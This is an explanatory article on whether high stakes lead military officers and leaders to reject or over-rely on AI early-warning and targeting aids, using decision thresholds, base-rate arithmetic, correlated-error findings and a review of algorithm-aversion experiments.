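# Do high stakes make military decision-makers reject AI warnings and targeting advice?

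## What do algorithm aversion and automation bias mean for a military decision aid?

A military decision aid, often called a decision-support system, is software that gives an officer or a political leader an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces now field aids based on machine learning. Users show automation bias when they rely on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice despite good evidence that following it would give better results. Some laboratory experiments find that people avoid algorithms more often when a decision is more serious. If officers and leaders react that way to advice about an incoming attack or about whom to strike, armed forces may be slow to adopt tools that work, or their people may use those tools erratically.

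Suppose an air-defence officer watches an aircraft approach and judges it hostile. The software on the console labels it friendly. The officer has a few seconds to keep the first judgement or give it up. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a task of this shape to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified an aircraft as friendly or enemy, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirmed or revised their answer. The researchers sorted the results for AI advice by whether the advice was right and whether the cadet followed it:

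| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The case goes in the top right cell if the aircraft really is friendly and the officer fires anyway, and in the bottom left if the aircraft is hostile and the officer lets it through because of the label.

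These cells record outcomes, though, and a single outcome is weak evidence of a habit. Suppose an aid labels 90 per cent of aircraft correctly, an officer gets 70 per cent right on a murky night, and their errors are independent. The aid is right and the officer wrong for 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of aircraft; the reverse holds for 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 per cent. So when the two disagree, the aid is right about 79 per cent of the time (27 out of 34). If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the officer should follow the aid, even though about one disagreement in five will then be counted as automation bias. On a clear day the same officer gets 95 per cent right, and the aid is right in only 32 per cent of disagreements. Rejecting its advice is then sensible, although about a third of those rejections will be counted as algorithm aversion.

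Showing that someone rejected an aid out of algorithm aversion requires evidence about what that person knew. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) collects two dozen definitions of the term and finds that they conflict. Some include any general dislike of algorithms. Others refer to a loss of confidence after seeing an algorithm err, or a habit of discounting a computer's advice more heavily than identical human advice. The paper itself uses the term only when people clearly know that doing without the algorithm lowers their expected result. This strict definition suits military aids best, because an officer who has never seen an aid's test results has no good evidence that rejecting its advice will make the result worse.

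Automation bias also takes two forms, and the table covers only one of them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. An aid that misses a real threat can lead to an omission error, and one that gives a false alarm can lead to a commission error. Kahn and colleagues could observe only commission errors, because cadets who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer.

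An automated aid can bias its users and still leave them better off, as Skitka found in an experiment with 80 students. The students worked through simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that prompted them about events. They knew that the monitor could err but that the gauges were always right. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who worked without one. On six occasions it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The group with the monitor still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84.

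### What the aids take in and put out

An early-warning aid uses sensor or intelligence data to estimate whether an attack is coming or under way. For a missile attack, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors and radars track objects in flight. The aid's output might be a probability of attack, a count of missiles and a likely area of impact. A targeting aid detects, identifies or ranks possible targets. It uses data such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and personal records to label an image or produce a list of candidates. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, Israel's forces have used two others, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants.

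The time available to decide varies a good deal. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, and detecting and reporting it takes up part of that. A leader who receives intelligence that a neighbour is preparing an invasion may have weeks. For targeting decisions, the time available ranges from seconds in air defence to days for a planned strike on a building.

The two kinds of aid differ most in how easily users can check them. Someone who doubts a targeting aid can often send another drone, ask a second analyst or wait for the vehicle to move. An early-warning crew can compare satellite and radar data and consider whether an attack makes political sense, but it can't send anyone to look. A targeting cell may also see hundreds of recommendations and learn how some of them turned out. Nuclear attack has a base rate (how often the thing warned of is really present, before considering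 the warning) so close to zero that no early-warning crew has a record of correct alarms to learn from. It is therefore much easier in targeting to get good evidence that an aid outperforms its user, and to prove aversion in the strict sense.

The West Point study had the checking problem on a small scale. In its harder rounds, one of the three features that distinguished the aircraft could be completely hidden, so cadets could not verify the advice by eye. The researchers excluded those rounds when they counted biases.

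### Stakes are not difficulty, uncertainty or haste

The stakes of a decision are how much can be gained or lost by it. An analyst who counts vehicles in a blurred image for a training exercise risks very little. If the same count determines whether artillery fires on a road that refugees use, lives depend on it. The stakes are higher in the second case, but the image and the deadline are the same, so the task is equally difficult and the evidence equally uncertain.

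Experiments on military tasks often vary difficulty, uncertainty or time pressure rather than the stakes. Kahn and colleagues raised all three by giving cadets ten or seven seconds and obscuring parts of the aircraft, while the stakes stayed hypothetical. Those pressures may make people rely more on the machine. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when the algorithms do better on average and decisions have to be quick. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites evidence that people without expertise rely on AI more as a task becomes more complex. In a real crisis, the stakes, confusion and time pressure all rise together. If high stakes discourage reliance and time pressure encourages it, the net effect could go either way, and watching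 officers in a crisis would not separate the two effects.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, which may be to follow it, ignore it or give it partial weight. The review concludes that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Skitka's students did the reverse and relied on a machine they underrated. On average they guessed that the monitor's directives were correct 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed directives that contradicted gauges they knew to be infallible. A survey in which officers report low trust in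 AI is thus weak evidence that they would reject its advice on duty.

An armed force should want calibrated reliance, meaning that people follow advice as far as its accuracy in the situation justifies. It should worry about inconsistent reliance, where people follow advice in some cases and reject equally good advice in others, depending on the person, unit or moment.

Adoption, an institution's decision to buy, field and authorise a system, can almost by itself determine whether people rely on it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots. Their manual tells them to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots' private opinions of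 the computer therefore have little effect on whether they rely on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that organisations can use the same technology differently depending on their doctrine, training and certification. Adoption can also fail to produce any reliance. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* warns that public money could be spent on fielding a system that soldiers distrust and leave unused.

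### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is a choice between a human and an algorithm. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students played a businessperson who had to assign a service either to an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success or to a human expert with a 60 per cent chance. Success paid €4, so choosing the human reduced the expected payment by 40 cents. Both options involve handing over the whole task, whereas a decision aid leaves the decision with its user. People's choices also depend heavily on the alternative to the algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people could stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate or on another participant's, and 88 per cent chose the algorithm. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 per cent did.

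For yes-or-no questions such as friend or enemy, researchers often use the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after receiving advice. But a person whose first answer already matches the advice has nothing to switch, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements. At West Point, each of the 236 cadets did five of the easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes roughly 520 trials; the analysis covers 516. So the count of "algorithm aversion" apparently includes rounds where correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, which would inflate it. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that avoid this problem. The first is how often people who are wrong at first switch to the right answer when the AI gives it. The second is how often people who are right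 at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

Where the answer is a number, such as a probability of attack, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An officer who first estimates 20 per cent, sees the aid's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has given the advice a weight of 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, on a scale from zero (ignoring it) to one (adopting it outright). This measure is unreliable when the advice is very close to the first estimate, and results vary with the method of calculation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.44 for a human expert's advice, but 0.55 under a regression in which large disagreements count for more.

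None of these numbers alone shows a reaction to machines, because people discount advice from nearly everyone. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards advice, although moving halfway towards a randomly chosen adviser's view would generally make them more accurate. Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by giving identical advice under two labels. In one of the team's experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw the figure of 163 pounds. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who believed it came from other people. The team also tested 70 US national security professionals, who took less advice than lay people did. They heavily discounted both human and algorithmic advice, so a test with only an algorithm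 would have made them look clearly averse to algorithms. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that studies comparing the two sources have mixed results, with recent ones tending to find that the source makes no difference.

An experiment could hold accuracy fixed and test whether people rely less on a machine as stakes rise, and whether their reliance on it falls further than their reliance on a human adviser. Suppose the weight people give a machine's advice drops from 0.50 in a low-stakes version of a task to 0.30 in a high-stakes version. If the weight they give a human's advice drops just as far, they are relying less on advice in general, and replacing the software with a staff officer would not help. If the weight on human advice also starts at 0.50 but drops only to 0.45, then 0.15 of the machine's 0.20 loss is specific to machines.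 The spread matters as well as the average. A mean of 0.30 could describe officers who all move three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or a force in which three officers in ten adopt it outright and the rest ignore it, which a commander would find much harder to plan around.

If higher stakes made people rely less on machine advice but not on human advice, that would count as algorithm aversion only if following the machine's advice still gave the better expected result at those stakes. Whether it does depends partly on the decision threshold, which is the probability of a real threat above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting.

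## When is it reasonable to discount a machine's advice because more is at stake?

An officer who must either act or hold back can make two mistakes. Call the loss from wrongly acting C_FA (FA for false alarm) and the loss from wrongly holding back C_M (M for miss). Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given everything the officer knows, including the aid's advice. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FA, because it is a mistake only if there is no threat. Holding back has an expected loss of p × C_M. Acting is better when (1 − p) × C_FA is smaller than p × C_M, and rearranging that gives the decision threshold:

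act if p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

Medical theorists derived the same rule for when a physician should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though physicians have not widely used it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Substituting C_M for B and C_FA for H gives the formula above. The rule assumes that no further test is available.

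High stakes alone are no reason to demand more certainty from an aid, because the threshold for acting on its advice depends on the ratio of the loss from a false alarm (C_FA) to the loss from a miss (C_M). If both losses grow a hundredfold, the threshold stays the same. It rises if only C_FA grows, as when a suspected fighter walks from an empty track into a crowded apartment block. If only C_M grows, for instance because the suspect turns out to be carrying a bomb towards a barracks, the threshold falls and the officer should act on weaker evidence.

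### A flag on a possible target

Suppose that 40 per cent of the candidates a targeting aid examines are hostile, and that the aid flags 90 per cent of the hostile candidates and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it flags 360 of the 400 who are hostile and 60 of the 600 who are innocent. The probability that a flagged candidate is hostile is therefore 360 ÷ 420, or 86 per cent.

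Of every seven candidates the aid flags, six are hostile, so a flag means about an 86 per cent chance that the candidate is hostile. If wrongly striking is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the officer needs a chance of at least 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent, and should accept the flag. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 per cent and the flag is no longer enough. The switch comes at a ratio of six to one. An officer who refuses to strike at nine to one is behaving sensibly, even though the aid will be right in six of every seven refusals. A researcher who looked only at outcomes would count those six as algorithm aversion.

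The same calculation can make it reasonable to discount the aid when it does not flag a candidate, if the threshold for acting is low rather than high. Of the 580 candidates that the aid leaves unflagged, 40 are hostile, which is 7 per cent. Suppose the action is only to change course or send a patrol to look, so that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 5 per cent, so the officer should act even though the aid has not flagged the candidate.

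Two officers can also disagree about a flag without either being averse to algorithms. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the medical formula to reflect how heavily the decision-maker counts the harm of treatment against the harm of disease. If one officer accepts the ratio of four to one and another counts the death of an innocent person twice as heavily, the second officer's ratio is eight to one and the threshold is 89 per cent. Only the first officer would then strike on the 86 per cent flag. Better software would not remove this difference, because it comes from a disagreement about losses, although to a commander it looks like inconsistent reliance on the aid.

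The source of the advice doesn't appear in the formula. A human analyst who flagged 90 per cent of hostile and 10 per cent of innocent candidates would leave the officer with the same 86 per cent probability and the same decision. So a threshold high enough to justify rejecting a machine's flag also justifies rejecting one from an equally accurate person.

### When a check is worth its cost

Officers can often look again before they decide, and then the overall size of the stakes does matter. In the illustrative four-to-one case, a wrong strike counts as a loss of 4 and a miss as a loss of 1. After a flag, one candidate in seven is innocent, so striking at once has an expected loss of 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57, and holding fire has an expected loss of 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. A perfect check would prevent every wrong strike, so checking can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.57. If the drone and staff time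 for the check adds a loss of 0.6, the officer should strike without it.

If both losses are a hundred times larger but the check still adds a loss of 0.6, the threshold remains 80 per cent, while the check now saves up to 57. It is then clearly right not to strike on the flag alone, even though the aid is as accurate as before.

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this reasoning into a rule with two thresholds for the probability of disease. A physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For a perfect check with a fixed cost k, the lower threshold is k ÷ C_M and the upper one is 1 − k ÷ C_FA. If a false alarm loses 4, a miss loses 1 and a check costs 0.6, checking makes sense between 60 and 85 per cent, so the flag's 86 per cent is just too high to justify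 a check. If both losses are a hundred times larger and the check costs the same, checking makes sense between 0.6 and 99.85 per cent, so the same flag should be checked.

Real checks make mistakes. If a human analyst has the same error rates as the aid, and the two err independently, asking the analyst saves 0.43, compared with 0.57 for an error-free check. If the analyst agrees with the flag, the probability that the candidate is hostile rises to 98 per cent, which is enough to justify a strike even at nine to one. If the analyst disagrees, it drops to 40 per cent. An officer who won't strike on the aid's flag alone but will strike once an analyst agrees may therefore be using both sources properly.

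The argument depends on the downside of checking staying fixed as the stakes rise, and in war much of that downside is delay. If a hostile target may escape while the officer checks, higher stakes also increase the loss from its escape. In the four-to-one case, a perfect check whose only downside is delay is worth making if the chance of escape is below two-thirds, whether the losses are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100. Larger stakes justify more checking only if part of the downside, such as an hour of an analyst's time, does not grow with them.

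*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this trade-off for an intelligence analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for another signal. In each period, the analyst updates the probabilities of the adversary's possible stages of preparation, projects when an attack might come, and weighs the drawbacks of an alert against the value of waiting. A warning that arrives too late for the planned response counts as a miss. Waiting is a way to check a warning, and even the absence of signals can be informative. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the days before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted.

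### What one alarm means, and what a second adds

In early warning, the base rate of attack is so low that almost every alarm can be false even when the aid is highly accurate. Suppose an aid reviews its data at regular intervals and an attack is under way in one interval in a million. It raises an alarm in 99 per cent of intervals with an attack and in 0.1 per cent of those without. A billion intervals would contain 1,000 attacks and produce 990 true alarms and about a million false ones. The probability of an attack given a single alarm is therefore about 0.1 per cent, although the aid is right in 99.9 per cent of intervals.

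An alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack if a second aid with the same error rates also raises one and the two aids' errors are independent. Both would raise a false alarm together in only one quiet interval in a million, or about 1,000 times in the billion, and both would detect 980 of the 1,000 attacks. When both raise an alarm, the probability of an attack is therefore about 50 per cent.

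In a crisis, a single alarm can be as likely to be genuine as two alarms in calm times. If political tension raises the base rate to one in 1,000, the probability that a single alarm is genuine is also about 50 per cent. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that the United States and Russia follow a similar rule, requiring both satellite and radar indications in calm times but only one kind in a crisis. Accepting a single alarm is only as reliable as the estimate of how much the crisis has raised the base rate. It also fails if a crisis produces more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to 1 per cent, the probability falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

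Whether a 50 per cent chance of attack is enough depends on the action. Waking a senior officer does so little harm compared with missing an attack that a 0.01 per cent chance might justify it, and even one alarm on a calm day makes an attack more likely than that. Launching missiles in response to a false alarm could begin a nuclear war. If a country's forces would survive an attack and could retaliate afterwards, waiting adds comparatively little to the loss, and the threshold for launching before impact might be 99 per cent or higher. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a parallel argument about institutions, that states confident of their ability to strike back are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A leader can therefore treat an alarm as a good reason to call a conference but a very poor reason to launch, without trusting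 the machine any less.

All of this assumed that the two aids err independently. Engineers speak of common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly separate channels at once, and the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes that it is often a substantial part of the risk when inspectors find a deficiency at a plant. Suppose that a tenth of each aid's false alarms come from a cause that also triggers the other. The two then raise a false alarm together in about one quiet interval in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independent aids would. The table gives the resulting probabilities of attack, all of them illustrative:

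| Evidence | Base rate one in a million | Base rate one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, errors independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 1% of false alarms shared | 8% | 99% |
| Two alarms, 10% of false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |

On a calm day, even a 1 per cent overlap removes most of the second alarm's value. In a crisis, the same overlap hardly affects the decision at a threshold of 90 per cent, but determines it at 99.5 per cent.

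Machine-learning aids from different makers may share more errors than a buyer would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Both studies tested general-purpose models, and Spiro's are now old. The questions were also very different from reading infrared signatures, so the figures can't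 be applied to missile warning. The studies are still good evidence that buying from two suppliers does not by itself produce independent errors.

Combining data from different sensors can also create a shared cause of error. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China's attempts to fuse data from several kinds of sensor compromise its requirement for independent confirmation. The problem is older than machine learning. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, which found that conflicting sensor data were the norm in the American warning system. Carter also thought that too much redundancy might make both false alarms and misses more likely, because each added sensor makes the processing more complex and can introduce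 a common failure.

### Can anyone know the accuracy of a warning that has never been needed?

These calculations need error rates, and no early-warning system has ever faced a real nuclear attack. That only partly justifies a leader in treating the system's accuracy as unknowable and ignoring its alarms whatever the tests show, because accuracy involves several different quantities.

False alarms can happen without an attack, so peacetime provides plenty of evidence about them. Barrett and colleagues use figures from the American system for 1977 to 1983, when operators held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to investigate a first indication from a single sensor system. Rarer failures are harder to measure. To estimate the probability of an event that has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then update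 on the n non-events. This gives an average estimate of 1 ÷ (n + 2). If a new aid gave no false alarms in 1,000 representative trials, its estimated false-alarm rate would be about 0.1 per cent, with a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate exceeds 0.3 per cent. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about a million trials without a false alarm. On a calm day, a single aid would need roughly that rate for its alarm to mean a 50 per cent chance of attack.

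Armed forces can also test other parts of the system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a US Strategic Command instruction that sets a numerical reliability for command procedures, defined as the probability that crews receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. This number is useful to planners, but it does not indicate whether the alarm behind the order was true.

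The detection rate in a real attack is much harder to establish. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, which raises the risk of flaws, and that an adversary might hack or deceive the algorithms. Uncertainty about the detection rate has only a modest effect on the probability of attack after one alarm. In the illustrative crisis, cutting the detection rate from 99 to 50 per cent lowers that probability from 50 to 33 per cent. The uncertainty matters far more when the aid gives no alarm, because an aid that misses half of all attacks offers little reassurance.

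Doubt about the false-alarm rate justifies a much larger discount. Suppose a leader thinks the aid's rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, perhaps because nobody has tested it against deception. The average is about 5 per cent, so one alarm in the crisis implies only a 2 per cent probability of attack. The base rate is the least certain input, and testing sensors cannot make an estimate of an adversary's intentions more precise. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence.

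So the objection justifies caution about early-warning aids, but it gives much less reason to prefer human judgement. Watch officers have no record of recognising real nuclear attacks either, and people estimate the base rate from the same limited history. A leader would need a specific reason to think the machine more fallible than a person, such as training data that omitted the conditions at the time of the warning. The objection is also weak for targeting aids, because armed forces can test them on images whose contents they already know.

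### What would still count as aversion

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate aversion from other failures by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's own first answer and the AI's. Suppose an aid and an officer disagree about 100 candidates, and following the aid has the lower expected loss for 70 of them. An officer who follows the aid 40 times relies on it too little. An officer who follows it 70 times, but often on the wrong candidates, relies on it the right amount and loses only by failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Training officers to trust the aid more would help the first officer but not the second.

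The comparison works only if the scoring uses the losses the officer actually faces. A researcher who marks each answer only as right or wrong is treating a false alarm and a miss as equally bad (C_FA = C_M), which puts the threshold at 50 per cent. Officers who had learned to treat a wrong strike as nine times worse than a miss would then appear averse to the aid.

Fear of blame may also lead an officer to discount a machine's advice. If an officer expects a court martial for a wrong strike that followed software's advice, but a reprimand for one that followed an analyst's, the officer's personal C_FA is higher for machine advice. Rejecting the software may then be prudent for the officer but bad for the force. The remedy would be to change how the force assigns responsibility, since the officer may already think the software is perfectly accurate.

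A convincing test for aversion would remove each of these reasons. The experimenter would tell people the base rate and the aid's error rates, fix the losses, rule out further checks, and include a human adviser with the same record. In the illustrative four-to-one case, someone who accepts those losses and still rejects an 86 per cent flag is giving up expected value. Multiplying both losses by a hundred should then make no difference. Money is an imperfect way to scale the losses, because losing €400 may feel more than a hundred times as bad as losing €4. Filiz and colleagues avoided this problem by asking students to choose between an algorithm and a less reliable human expert. With only two outcomes, anyone who prefers success to failure should choose the algorithm, however large the prize.

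## Do people rely less on algorithms when more is at stake, and why?

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term in its title with five experiments. Participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done or how many airline passengers had departed from a US state. Some first watched a statistical model make predictions, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. They then chose whether to rely on the model's predictions or a person's. People who had seen the model make mistakes became much less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the person.

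The experiments did not vary the stakes, so they show only how people react to seeing an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not watched the model either preferred it or were indifferent, yet later papers have often cited the experiments as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. Far fewer researchers have tested whether people avoid algorithms more when more is at stake.

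### Two experiments that found more aversion at higher stakes

In the clearest test, by Filiz and colleagues, 143 students chose between an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success and a human expert with a 60 per cent chance. Before choosing, each student saw one of six services and rated how serious it was from 0 to 10. Success depended on a card drawn from a pack that the students could inspect, so that they would not doubt the odds.

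The researchers predicted that aversion would become rarer as the services became graver. People try harder when a result matters, they reasoned, and anyone who thinks carefully about 70 versus 60 per cent should choose 70. The students did the opposite:

| Service | Mean gravity rating | Chose the algorithm | Chose the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 13 | 11 |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 13 | 12 |
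| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 10 | 12 |
| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 14 | 9 |
| Matchmaking | 6.33 | 18 | 6 |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 19 | 6 |

For the three higher-stakes services, 49 per cent of students chose the expert over the algorithm, compared with 29 per cent for the other three (p = 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 70 experiments). Each extra point of perceived seriousness reduced the share choosing the algorithm by about four percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues called this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people gave up the better option most often where failure would do the most harm.

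Driving a car and forecasting the weather differ in many ways besides the stakes, though. Computers had produced weather forecasts for decades by the time of the experiment in 2020, while driverless cars were still a novelty. A student may have found a 70 per cent success rate easier to believe for one than for the other. To check for such explanations, Filiz and colleagues split the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the split by stakes produced a significant difference. The next largest difference came from splitting them by how often machines already do the job (p = 0.056). With only six services, the check can't do much to separate two explanations that overlap this closely.

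Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, avoided that problem by using a single scenario. They asked 150 students at the same German university to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. An experienced management consultant was right in 60 cases out of 100, and a specialised computer program in 70. Half the students read that a wrong decision would slightly reduce turnover and profit, and the other half that it would reduce them dramatically and threaten the company's existence.

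When the consequences were minor, 13 of 75 students (17.3 per cent) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7 per cent) when they were serious. The difference narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The experiment was also too small to detect a difference of this size reliably, since an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 160 people in each condition.

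Among the 99 business students the difference was much larger. Six of 52 chose the consultant when little was at stake (11.5 per cent), compared with 17 of 47 when the company might fail (36.2 per cent, p = 0.008). Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students were more familiar with business decisions. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 students, mostly from automotive engineering, who show the opposite pattern. Seven of 23 chose the consultant when the consequences were minor (30 per cent), compared with six of 28 when they were serious (21 per cent). Fifty-one people are too few to establish a reverse effect, but the business students account for all of the overall difference, so it may not hold for people with other training.

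The students earned €1 for a success whether the imaginary company faced a small dip in profit or bankruptcy, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents in expected pay either way. With so little money at stake, some may have picked the consultant because it seemed the responsible thing for a manager to do. The instructions also described the consultant as "highly respected", with many years of specialisation, and gave the program no comparable credentials. A manager whose company might collapse could value such a reputation for reasons unrelated to the success rate, such as having to explain the decision afterwards.

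### Experiments with different results

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, varied the severity of a mistake and found almost no change in how people treated machines relative to humans. Their 709 participants read that either a human or an algorithm had wrongly rejected John's application for a job or a mortgage, with mild or severe consequences for him. On a five-point scale, people found the algorithm's error less acceptable than the human's (2.59 compared with 2.81) and were keener to stop using the algorithm than to fire the human (3.38 compared with 2.44). Severe consequences upset people more, but equally so for both decision-makers. The only exception was that people were slightly less inclined to recommend more training for the human when the outcome was severe, while their wish to improve the algorithm stayed the same.

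This result limits the general claim but does not contradict the German experiments. Renier and colleagues measured reactions to an error that had already happened to someone else, and their participants never had to choose an adviser. A person can prefer a human adviser beforehand and still judge a human's mistake and an algorithm's the same way afterwards.

The kind of task may matter as much as the stakes. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that presenting the same task as more objective increases both. Their shorter article, *Let the Machine Decide*, also lists the scope of a task's consequences among the things that determine whether consumers adopt an algorithm. Subjectivity can't explain the pattern in the six services, because three-quarters of the students assigned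 to matchmaking, surely the most subjective of the six, chose the algorithm. It could still matter for a military aid, since deciding whether a man on a roof is a combatant seems more subjective than deciding whether a radar track is a missile.

Experiments on how physical danger affects operators' use of automation have produced conflicting results. Perkins and colleagues (2010), in *Designing for Human-Centered Systems*, found that people used a route planner's recommendations less when the drive involved more hazards. Lyons and Stokes (2012), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, had 40 people choose a convoy route using advice from a human aide and information from an automated map. As the risk of attack on the routes rose, participants relied less on the human. If an experiment has no human adviser, a drop in reliance on a machine could just as well reflect a general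 reluctance to take advice.

The most striking evidence against the claim that high stakes make people reject algorithms comes from a staged emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had people follow a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot navigated badly on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot directed participants to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it fail. Some may have guessed that the emergency was staged, and there was no human guide for comparison, but this was one of the few experiments in which people had reason to think they were in danger themselves.

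Being used to serious decisions is different from facing one now. The US national security professionals who discounted all advice in the study by Logg and colleagues work in a field where errors can be serious. In the study, they estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals were about as accurate as a sample of lay people when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from an algorithm, because they took less of it.

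So the professionals' reluctance made their forecasts worse. The stakes were too low to explain it, since the prize for accuracy was a better chance of winning an iPad. The professionals differed from the lay sample in sex and age as well as expertise: 67 of the 70 were men, and their average age was 46. The result is better evidence that experienced people trust their own judgement than that high stakes make them rely less on algorithms.

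### Why might higher stakes put people off machines?

People who follow an expert's advice can share the blame if things go wrong, but it is harder to share blame with a computer. Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine they were patients, and found that they accepted a recommendation to have an operation more often from a doctor than from a computer. Renier and colleagues explain that one reason was that patients can shift responsibility to a human more easily. In their own study, participants held a human more accountable than an algorithm for the same mistake (3.85 compared with 3.23 out of five). If worse outcomes bring more blame, people should want to share it more as the stakes rise.

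There is little evidence for that last step. In the story of John's rejected application, people assigned no more blame or accountability when the outcome was severe than when it was mild. The experiment also did not include a person who had accepted an algorithm's advice, so it cannot show whether people who blame an algorithm less blame its user more. Some indirect evidence suggests that using an algorithm can harm a professional's standing. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm before making a medical decision.

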